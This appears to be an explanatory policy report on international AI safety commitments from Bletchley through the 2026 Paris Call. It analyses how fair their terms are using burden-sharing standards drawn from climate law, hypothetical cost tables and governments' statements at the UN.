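# Perceived Fairness and Compliance in International AI Safety Commitments

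## AI safety commitments and the countries that make them

International AI safety commitments are public promises by governments and companies about how they will build, test and oversee advanced artificial intelligence. Most have been made since late 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. They mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few companies can build these models, because training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Most of those companies and chips are in the United States and China. A handful of countries can therefore determine whether a promise about frontier AI has any practical effect, while nearly every country has a stake in the result. This imbalance raises the questions of whether governments see the promises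 as fair and whether that perception affects who joins and who complies.

### Promises by states and promises by companies

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that no court or treaty body can enforce. A government that breaks one risks criticism and some loss of trust the next time it wants something from the other signers. A company risks the same, and legislators may also respond by passing a law. Because no judge settles what the words mean, each signer interprets them for itself, which makes the drafting important.

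States that sign a declaration make promises about their own policy and answer to one another. Companies make promises about what happens inside their laboratories, which foreign governments usually cannot inspect. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises of this kind, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives a role to each company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies are to share details that they withhold from the public with "trusted actors", including home governments, and to take those governments' input on risk limits "as appropriate". A country with no frontier developer can read what the companies publish, but the text gives it no specific way to get the withheld details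 or give input on risk limits.

### The main instruments

| Date | Instrument | Who signed | What they promised | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | The G7 governments wrote it; companies choose whether to follow it | Actions on testing, security and disclosure | Optional reports through the OECD |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperation on understanding frontier risks | None |
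| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, with more by February 2025 | To set risk thresholds and stay below them | Publish a safety framework by the next summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Governments at India's AI Impact Summit | Cooperation on access to AI and on trustworthy AI | No permanent secretariat to report to |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Mostly requests: testing, shared standards, a possible international body | None |
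| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | 9 governments and 9 companies on the Dutch list of 10 November | Shared evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident sharing | Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings; no deadline |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown Call to Action | The summit as a body, with Barbados and the UN as hosts | An appeal for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries | None announced |

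The Seoul commitments come closest to a rule that requires action once a defined condition is met. Each company undertook to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, to check how near its models were to them, and to explain what it would do on reaching them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This is a strong promise, but each company sets its own thresholds and may later revise its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. Outsiders could most easily check whether a company had published its framework by the summit in France in February 2025. By that month, further organisations had joined the original sixteen companies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

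Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, initiated the Call for Control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to trusted evaluation. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The first request is addressed to companies, none of which signed. The other two are addressed to governments, including the signers, but almost any activity would count as exploring or further developing something, so a signer would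 struggle to break the call.

Leaders could keep adding their names to the call after it was published. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after publication. By 25 September, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the appeal at Bridgetown went to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states there for a framework on AI risk within a year. That agreement does not exist yet, so states cannot yet comply with it.

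Companies are also making new pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia have agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland.

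Nobody manages these promises as a system. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, observe that the summits have grown in scale and participation but still depend on informal structures, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by each host. A host therefore has no duty to check what happened to the promises made at earlier summits.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which requires little of either. Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety* describes it as an agreement on a shared understanding of frontier risks. The Call for Control and the Paris Call are more specific, and neither country appears on their published lists. Changes of government and of mood evidently affect which countries sign, as well as how demanding the text is. At the February 2025 summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance argued for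 putting "pro-growth" policies ahead of safety, and the United States refused to sign even a general statement. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Britain refused too. Twenty-one months later, Britain signed the Paris Call, which has more concrete content than that statement.

### The Paris Call, phrase by phrase

The Paris Call is useful to study because states and companies signed the same document, and because it mixes firm and loose wording. Its official lists of signatories differ. The first-day list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra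 Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and it is unclear from the two lists whether it withdrew or there was a clerical error. On 23 November President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders", according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). He did not name them, so the Dutch page remains the fuller official list.

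The wording also changed. In the Canadian version, signers want immediate results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list verification. The difference is one word in a preamble, but verification is what would let one party check on another.

A promise creates a checkable duty when an outsider can tell who must do what, by when, and whether they have done it. Several passages of the Paris Call go some way towards that:

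- Signers "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Anyone can look to see whether the repository exists. The publisher decides which findings are sensitive, however, and there is no date.
- Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. An outsider can confirm that a disclosure exists, though hardly that it is complete.
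- Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is the most concrete technical promise in the document: a company either has such a mechanism or lacks one. But only someone with access to the company's systems could find out, and the signers named no inspector.
- Policymakers commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. A journalist could check this in an afternoon, country by country.

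The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first qualifier lets the developer decide when testing is called for, and the second ties the duty to whatever the developer already does. For example, a company that already gives outside evaluators two days with a finished model can truthfully cite that as its existing practice.

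Other passages also use verbs that don't commit the signers to action. Developers "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique for stripping the safeguards out of a model, but this doesn't require them to do anything about it. Policymakers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This point may matter most to a country without a frontier industry, but no signer has promised to legislate. The signers also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing news of serious incidents, which leaves them free to conclude that it would not.

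One sentence in the Paris Call looks far stricter than the rest. It commits signers to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by competent national authorities. How much this demands depends on the country. Companies must already obey any binding standards, and where a country has none, they have nothing to comply with. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint by the French group CeSIA that the call lacks teeth. The complaint seems right about outside testing but a little harsh about publication and shutdown mechanisms. Macron has since argued that companies should have to agree to the principles before they gain access to markets. A government that acted on this would bring the call closer to a rule, at least for companies that want to sell there.

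### Who has the compute and the models

Published figures on where AI computing power is located are incomplete, and the best known are somewhat old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, catalogued large AI clusters and estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of their computing power and China about 15%. The catalogue covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so these shares are rough. Researchers at Oxford found in the same year that only about thirty countries hosted data centres with specialised AI chips. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. Companies have installed many chips since these estimates were made, so the exact proportions may well have shifted.

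Of the sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments, nine have their headquarters in the United States. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have two each, and Canada, China and France have one each. Of the nine companies on the Paris list, four are American, one is German and one is Italian, and none of those three governments is on the Dutch list. Six of the nine companies therefore made promises in an agreement that their home government had not joined when the Dutch list appeared. If one of them broke its promises, the government best placed to investigate would have made no commitment under the agreement.

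The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes a note predicting that countries that can neither build frontier models nor get the hardware to train them "will have to choose between dependence and weakness". The note, whose contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls for mid-sized economies to build models together, so its contributors had reason to put the matter starkly. Still, the dependence is real, and it affects what these countries can offer in a negotiation. They have no frontier laboratory to restrain, but they can offer a market, political support, or their signature.

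In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries were party to all of them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The two figures do not show a trend, because the advisory body counted membership of particular initiatives and Guterres was referring to attendance at any discussion.

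### Joining, complying and changing anything

Participation means joining an agreement. Compliance means doing what one promised after joining. Adherence covers both, together with staying in.

A country can be missing from a list of signatories because it refused to sign or because nobody invited it. The United States refused in February 2025. Many of the 118 countries had no such choice, since some of the seven initiatives belonged to closed groups such as the G7. A table of signatories doesn't distinguish between the two cases, but only a refusal can be evidence of how a government judged the terms. Continued participation is even harder to observe, because voluntary commitments seldom have a formal exit and a signer that loses interest can just stop participating.

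Compliance is also different from effect. A signer complies if it does at least what it promised, while the effect of the promise is the difference between what the signer does and what it would have done anyway. Suppose a developer already gives outside evaluators ten days with each new model and would continue to do so without a promise. If it promises at least five days and keeps giving ten, it complies fully, but the promise has no effect. If it promises thirty days and gives twenty, it fails to comply, but evaluators get twice as long as before. A signer can therefore comply fully without changing its behaviour whenever it promises no more than it would have done anyway.

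In practice, observers can read what a company promised and sometimes find out what it did, but they have to estimate *b*, what it would have done had it never signed. A clause that requires only what is "consistent with existing practices" comes close to setting *p* equal to *b*, so perfect compliance would be the expected result even if no signer had changed anything.

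## Standards by which an agreement can be judged fair

A government that refuses to sign an agreement because the terms are unfair is applying some standard of fairness, even if it doesn't name one. Most of the standards in use are much older than AI. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the international lawyer Thomas Franck divided fairness into two parts that can vary independently. One is distributive justice, and the other is legitimacy, which depends on whether those who make and apply a rule follow the right process. This roughly matches the distinction between distributive fairness (who bears the costs and who gets the benefits) and procedural fairness (how parties make and run an agreement, including who has a say). A country can object to generous terms because others settled them without it, or accept the procedure and still get poor terms.

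### Who bears the costs and who gets the benefits

Under a standard of equal duties, every party takes on the same obligation. Albin (2002) pointed out in *Getting to Fairness* that parties who start out unequal still have to decide what to equalise. For example, the United States and Barbados could both promise to test every frontier model before release, but Barbados has no frontier developer, so the promise would cost it almost nothing. If both promised to run a national testing institute, Barbados would pay far more in proportion to its income.

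The standard of responsibility for the risk requires those who cause a problem to fix it. The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, argued that a party which gains an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens at least equal to that advantage. He was writing about rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. One objection is that nineteenth-century factory owners could not have known what carbon dioxide would do. Shue replied that ignorance is a reason not to punish people but doesn't remove their responsibility to repair the damage. Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, was less sure, and thought it unfair to count early emissions in full unless countries are responsible even for harm they could not have foreseen. AI developers would struggle to plead ignorance, since they and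 their governments have been signing statements about the risks since 2023.

Measurement is a bigger problem for AI than for climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and scientists can estimate each country's total. AI risk has no common unit. Compute is the most convenient substitute, but a careful laboratory with many chips may create less danger than a careless one with few. It is also unclear whether a data centre's risk belongs to the country that hosts it or to the home country of the company that runs it. And because the worst harms have not happened, responsibility would mostly mean paying for exposing others to danger, which is harder to price than damage. Page also discussed a related standard, "beneficiary pays", which for AI would make the countries that profit most from the models pay.

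Under the capacity-to-pay standard, contributions depend on wealth, regardless of who caused the problem. Shue argued that when everyone must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most, by which he meant a larger percentage of their resources. In his example, three parties have incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, and the poorest needs $750 to survive. A levy of one third takes only $300 from the poorest party, a tenth of what the richest pays, but leaves it with $600. Page thought the test should be spare capacity, which is what a country has left after meeting its citizens' basic needs. He also noticed that the standard doesn't explain why a rich country that did nothing to cause a problem should pay as much as an equally rich one that did. Under an AI agreement, a wealthy country without a frontier developer could have to pay heavily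 to test other countries' models.

A standard of need gives most to those who need it most, whatever the reason for their need. Albin distinguished it from compensation, which goes to those who have suffered a wrong. The related right to develop can excuse poorer countries from a restriction that would keep them poor. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) gives a reason to apply such standards across borders: countries already share an economy whose rules rest on coercion, so those rules need to be just. In an AI agreement, need could support either an exemption from some duties or a claim to compute, models and training. The claim to resources is easier to defend, because exemptions are riskier in AI than in climate agreements. One poor country's extra emissions do little damage by themselves, but a single dangerous model might do a great deal, and a developer could move to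 an exempt country to build it.

Equal shares per person counts people rather than states. Populous countries therefore get the largest share of whatever the parties divide, which benefits them if it is permission to use compute but burdens them if it is a cost, however poor they are. Climate negotiators have usually cared about dividing permissions. The preamble to the 1992 UN climate convention, which the International Court of Justice quoted in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, notes that emissions per person in developing countries were "still relatively low".

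### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) combines responsibility and capacity. Because states have contributed differently to environmental damage, they have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every state owes something but what they owe varies. The declaration gives two grounds for asking more of developed countries, which are the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. It also takes need into account by recognising a right to development and promising special priority to the least developed countries.

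According to the International Court of Justice, the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities guides how courts and governments interpret existing obligations but creates no new ones. They are to take into account a state's past and current emissions, its present capabilities and its circumstances. The Court described a spectrum from the most developed states to the least developed, with a group in between whose emissions and capabilities have both grown since 1992. A state's duties can therefore grow as it develops. The Court declined to treat "polluter pays", which rests on responsibility alone, as part of the law that applied, because the climate treaties do not contain it and states have not accepted that it binds them directly without a treaty.

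Applied to AI, the principle might require every signatory to report serious incidents, but only those with frontier developers to fund outside testing and admit inspectors. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the climate version as a model and would assign duties by level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation". All three measure what a country is able to do. The list omits the other half of the Rio formula, a country's past or present contribution to the risk. A country that leads in AI might well prefer this omission, because paying on the basis of ability would not amount to admitting that it had endangered anyone.

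### How parties make and apply the rules

For Albin, a fair say in the rules requires a place in the negotiations, influence over the agenda and procedures, access to the relevant information, and a full hearing. At the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, the American chair took important questions to small "Green Room" meetings of selected delegations. Many governments came to see these meetings as unrepresentative, and because the organisation decides by consensus, developing countries were able to reject the agenda they produced. A formal place also does little for a delegation of two people when five technical meetings run at once. A shortage of qualified staff would be a serious problem in AI talks, where a government without its own evaluators may be unable to tell whether a proposed test is any good. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*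 (2025) quotes a UN General Assembly text that calls for "full and equal representation of all countries" in AI governance, but representation alone would not provide those evaluators.

The second procedural standard is that like cases should follow the same rules. Franck gave the example of a plan to forgive the debts of countries whose names begin with the letters A to M. Nobody would think this fair, since the alphabet has nothing to do with debt. He did accept some exceptions. The main world trade agreement forbids members to favour some trading partners over others, yet lets rich members give temporary preference to the poorest countries' goods. Franck thought this was fair because it follows a general criterion and serves the agreement's purpose of expanding trade for everyone. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement could give low-income countries longer to comply, but it could not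 fairly test a Chinese model more strictly than an equally capable American one. Governments would probably argue most about which cases are alike, for instance whether a model that anyone can download should follow the same rules as one that its developer keeps on its own servers.

The standard of open reasons requires whoever makes a decision to explain it in terms that the other parties can check. This is only possible if the rule is reasonably clear. Franck compared two definitions of the continental shelf, the seabed over which a coastal state has rights. The 1958 convention extended it to whatever depth allowed exploitation of the seabed's resources, so the boundary moved with drilling technology. The 1982 convention gave distances and depths in numbers. A vague rule is easier to interpret in one's own favour, as with the phrase "as appropriate" in the Paris Call. However, a precise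 rule leaves less room to do justice in an unusual case. In AI, security also limits how much can be explained. An inspector who blocks a model because it can help to design a pathogen can't publish the full evidence. The parties could let a few trusted experts from different regions see it, though everyone else would have to take the experts' word for it.

### Reciprocity and equal status

Reciprocity, in the sense of keeping a promise on condition that others keep theirs, concerns how parties behave rather than what each one gets, so two parties can reciprocate faithfully under a lopsided bargain. Albin used the word for something close to this, negotiators' readiness to answer each other's concessions, and reported a disagreement about whether it belongs to fairness at all. The philosopher Brian Barry rejected it because it leaves out anyone with nothing to offer in return. Negotiators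 tend to regard it as essential, but they expect each party to concede as much as it is able to, rather than the same amount. This difference matters for AI because a country without frontier developers has no restraint to trade. The United States and China can each make restraint conditional on the other's, but under strict reciprocity such a country would have no claim on either of them, although an accident could harm it just as badly.

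Equal status means that each state is a full member of the community of states, not a ward of the others. For Franck, states have this status because they belong to that community. They may sign away particular powers by treaty but keep their basic rights. Shue illustrated the point with the sentence "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up". Anyone who says this seriously treats the other person as a servant, whatever the size of the mess.

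There is a good practical reason to judge how an agreement distributes benefits separately from whether it recognises states as equals. Suppose that five countries had a permanent right to license frontier training and gave every other country excellent models free of charge. The others might be richer than under any rival arrangement and still object to being permanent dependants, and more free models would not meet that objection. Theorists disagree about whether the two standards are distinct in principle. Some think that all justice is distributive and that equal status is one more good to share out, as votes and licences can be. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) sets out the opposing view that recognition is a relationship and can't be divided into shares. *What is a Fair International Society?* likewise separates economic inequality between states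 from claims about culture and identity.

### Four parties and one testing bill

In a hypothetical example, parties A, B, C and D must share a bill of 100 units for testing frontier models. Their shares of compute, which stand in for responsibility, are 75, 15, 8 and 2 per cent. Their shares of income are 45, 30, 20 and 5 per cent, and their shares of population are 5, 20, 25 and 50 per cent.

| Party | Equal division | By compute | By income | By population |
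|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 75 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 25 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| D | 25 | 2 | 5 | 50 |

A's bill is fifteen times as large under one respectable rule as under another, and D's varies by a factor of 25. A pays least when the bill is divided by population. The other three parties pay least when it is divided by compute, so if each party had one vote, they would outvote A three to one and charge it three quarters of the bill. Self-serving bias, the tendency to judge a rule fair because it costs oneself least, could easily arise here because every party can defend its cheapest rule with a recognised standard.

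Suppose also that the four parties' combined income is 1,000 units, so that A has 450 and D has 50. Equal division then takes about 6% of A's income and half of D's. Division by population charges each person the same amount, but it takes all of D's income because the average person in A earns ninety times as much as the average person in D. Division by income takes a tenth from everybody, which is the flat rate that Shue criticised, so someone who followed him strictly would charge A more than 45. If the parties excused D on grounds of need and divided its 5 units among the rest by income, A, B and C would pay about 47, 32 and 21, only slightly more than before, because D's share was so small.

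### A cap, a cut and a freeze

Limits on compute raise a different question, because they affect which parties can catch up with others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four published proposals that would ban any single training run above a fixed size, with limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ computing operations. The hypothetical limits below instead apply to each party's total compute. The parties start with 75, 15, 8 and 2 units, and each party's level after the cut becomes its ceiling.

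| Party | Today | Equal cap of 10 | Cut of one third | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 10 | 50 | 75 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 8 | 8, may grow to 10 | 5.3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 2, may grow to 10 | 1.3 | 2 |

Each limit is equal in some sense, since it applies the same ceiling, the same percentage or the same ban on growth to everyone. Only the cap ends A's lead. Under it, A gives up 65 of its 75 units and B gives up 5, while C and D may build until they have as much as A and B. A could call this unfair because it bears nearly all of the loss and bought its chips lawfully. D could also object, because it has ten times A's population but the same ceiling, so A is allowed ten times as much compute per person. Equal shares per person would divide the 40 permitted units as 2, 8, 10 and 20.

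After the cut, A still has five times as much compute as B and more than 37 times as much as D, and nobody may close the gap. A can say that it gave up 25 units when D gave up less than one. D can reply that it had almost nothing and lost a third of it, and can appeal to need or the right to develop. B ends up with 10 units under both the cap and the cut, but under the cap it is level with A and under the cut it has a fifth of what A has. If B accepts the cap and rejects the cut, it must be objecting to A's allowance, since its own is the same under both.

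The freeze is the easiest limit to present as neutral because no one has to give up compute they already have. But it also preserves A's full lead and bars the other three from catching up. They could call it unfair because it rewards whoever built up compute first, and if it were permanent, they could also object on grounds of equal status. A could still complain if its compute had been growing fastest, because it would then be giving up the most future compute.

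### When the standards conflict

There is no agreed rule for ranking these standards. *Fairness in the Eyes of Parties to the Paris Agreement* (Climate Policy, 2017) reports that governments in the climate talks disagreed considerably about how to interpret and weigh responsibility, capability and need. Years later, many states appealed to equity before the International Court of Justice but meant different things by it.

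Shue hoped that ranking would be unnecessary, because his principles all lead to the same conclusion about who should pay for protecting the environment. In the four-party example they agree in part, since A pays the most and D the least whether payments are based on compute or income. But A pays 75 in one case and 45 in the other, and negotiators have to specify an amount. Page argued that the principles diverge more than Shue supposed, and that a satisfactory answer would have to reconcile at least three of them.

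Another approach is to ask which division the parties would choose if they did not know which party they were, a test that Albin took from the philosopher John Rawls. This removes self-serving bias but does not always produce one answer. Someone who wanted to leave the poorest party with as much as possible would choose division by compute, which leaves D with 48 of its 50 units of income. Someone who wanted to avoid losing a large share of their income would choose division by income, under which no party loses more than a tenth, whereas division by compute would take a sixth of A's income.

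Negotiators usually combine the standards instead. Albin found that they treat fairness as "a balanced settlement of conflicting claims", and *Burden differentiation of greenhouse gas abatement* concluded that no scheme based on a single principle would satisfy enough countries. But combining standards requires weighting them. If compute gets weight *w* and income gets the rest, A pays 45 + 30*w*, B pays 30 − 15*w*, C pays 20 − 12*w* and D pays 5 − 3*w*. A wants *w* to be 0 and everyone else wants it to be 1. The formula reduces a dispute about justice to a dispute about one number, which is progress, but the standards provide no basis for choosing that number.

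The most promising approach accepts several standards of fairness instead of a single formula. Underdal and Wei (2015), in *Distributive Fairness*, compared fifteen interpretations of responsibility and capability and found that most gave similar results for most major economies, though results varied much more for Brazil and Russia. They proposed that governments recognise a limited range of interpretations as legitimate and accept pledges that fall within it. This suits voluntary commitments because each party can justify its pledge by its own standard without persuading the others to adopt it. It also rules out the most self-serving claims. If the four parties recognised only compute and income as standards, A could no longer call an offer of 5 units fair.

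The weakness is that the pledges may not cover all the testing. Under those two rules, A may legitimately offer 45, B 15, C 8 and D 2, a total of 70. Every party has then met a standard that all the others accept, but 30 of the 100 units of testing remain unfunded.

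## What governments have said is fair and unfair

A government that calls an AI agreement unfair seldom says what standard it is using, so outsiders have to infer it from what the government asks for and rejects. They now have far more statements to work from than they did a few years ago. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the same week, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes eleven governments from outside China and the Western AI powers. Jahangir and Hendrix chose the examples themselves, so the collection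 gives a good idea of the range of arguments but can't show how common each one is.

### Who decides and who gets access

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that efforts to slow frontier AI must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that existing gaps would widen if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back, and that a safety agenda could become a way to exclude countries from the technology. Dar also argued that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about those risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". His warning about gaps concerns distributive fairness, and his demand for a share in the decisions concerns procedural fairness.

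Dar wanted humans to keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, and he did not oppose slowing down. His speech suggests that Pakistan might accept a slowdown if a universal forum set the pace and countries that are behind could still get the technology. Pakistan had made the same complaint a year earlier, when its defence minister told a UN debate that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*.

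Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that because AI will affect every state, every state should have had the opportunity to shape the rules. Her argument was purely procedural. An agreement that a small group wrote and then opened for signature would fail her standard, even if every clause suited Barbados. At the Bridgetown summit in November, Mottley also called for access, saying that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. She raised safety as well, saying that participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

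The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa based their claims partly on the minerals they supply. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide", backed a proposed fund for building AI capacity, and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. He connected this to the continent's minerals and to beneficiation, which means processing ore in the country that mined it before export.

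The argument from minerals, unlike an appeal to need, presents African countries as contributors to the industry who are owed something in return. The minerals also give them some bargaining power, because a country that mines most of the world's cobalt can restrict exports. The Congolese government suspended cobalt exports in 2025 and later introduced quotas, mainly to raise the price. When a minister mentions cobalt in a speech, it is hard to tell whether this is a moral claim or a quiet threat, and it may well be both.

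Malaysia objected to burdens that AI already places on developing countries. Its foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that he objected to developing countries bearing the demands on water, energy and land while the main economic gains go elsewhere. Because this complaint is about where companies build rather than how they test, a safety agreement could satisfy every other government quoted here without addressing it.

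### The right to build

IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. He also called for more respect among nations in an increasingly multipolar world. His argument is closest to a standard of equal status. Free access to someone else's models would not meet that standard, because India wants to be a producer. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports a similar argument from the president of a much richer country, Emmanuel Macron of France, who said that every region should develop its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses.

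Jaishankar's principle that each nation may choose its own deployment strategy "consistent with its national goals and priorities" leaves it unclear whether other countries may object when that strategy endangers them. A country could have both a right to build models and a duty to test them, but Jaishankar does not mention such a duty in the quoted remarks.

Nigeria and Argentina objected to restriction more directly. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, read out a statement in which President Bola Tinubu refused to surrender the country's "technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control over AI innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate preemptively, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. These policies are meant to attract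 companies, and a common international standard would weaken their appeal by narrowing the difference between Argentina and stricter countries. Milei therefore has both an economic and a philosophical reason to oppose such a standard.

A country's income doesn't determine its position. Liberia is poorer than Nigeria and in the same region, but its UN ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that today's hesitation could become "tomorrow's catastrophe" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI, which would probably restrict developers more than anything governments have agreed to so far.

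The table sorts the main claims by the fairness standard each fits most closely. The last column is an inference from the speeches, because none of these governments described a specific agreement it would refuse.

| Government | Nearest standard | Agreement it would probably call unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Fair say; right to develop | A slowdown in which today's leaders license everyone else |
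| Barbados | Fair say | Good rules that a small group wrote |
| DR Congo, South Africa | Fair say; return for what they supply | Rules that leave Africa as an exporter of raw minerals |
| Malaysia | Fair division of costs and benefits | Rules that ignore the local costs of data centres |
| India | Equal status | One approved path for developing models |
| Nigeria | Right to develop | Broad restrictions based on worst-case fears |
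| Argentina | Freedom from prior control | Any licence required before development |

A single agreement could meet several of these demands, for instance by giving every state a vote and financing compute in poorer countries. Argentina would be harder to satisfy, because Milei objects to control itself, and letting more states vote on how to exercise that control would not remove his objection.

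### The United States and China

In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Xinhua reported. He said his government would watch the technology closely but encourage it rather than rein it in. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, reported that Trump declared the country would keep racing to become the undisputed leader. At the Security Council the next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. He added that the United States wanted its "allies and partners" to share in the benefits.

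American officials objected here to an international body having the authority to divide the burden, rather than to how a proposed agreement divides it. Offering the United States a smaller share of the costs would therefore not answer their objection. The offer of benefits also follows a different principle from the ones that Suminwa and Mottley invoked. It goes to allies and partners, whereas a claim based on need would apply to any poor country, whatever its alliances.

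The American position leaves room for some agreements. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, reached around the same time. Such a deal involves no international authority, so the United States could make it without contradicting Trump's speech. For Barbados, though, it has the defect Mottley described, because only two states wrote it and the risk affects everyone.

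China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be able to choose AI technology as it sees fit. He warned against forming cliques in the tech sector that force others to take sides, accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and asked countries to promote open-source models. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) also reports his call to give development and security equal weight. These appeals to equal status and the right to develop resemble the language of India and Pakistan much more than that of the United States.

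They also suit Chinese companies, which produce the best models that anyone can download. A government that adopts open models for the sake of fairness will often end up using Chinese ones. Kratsios's offer likewise suits American companies, since partners who share in American technology generally buy it from them. Each government therefore has a commercial reason to make its argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

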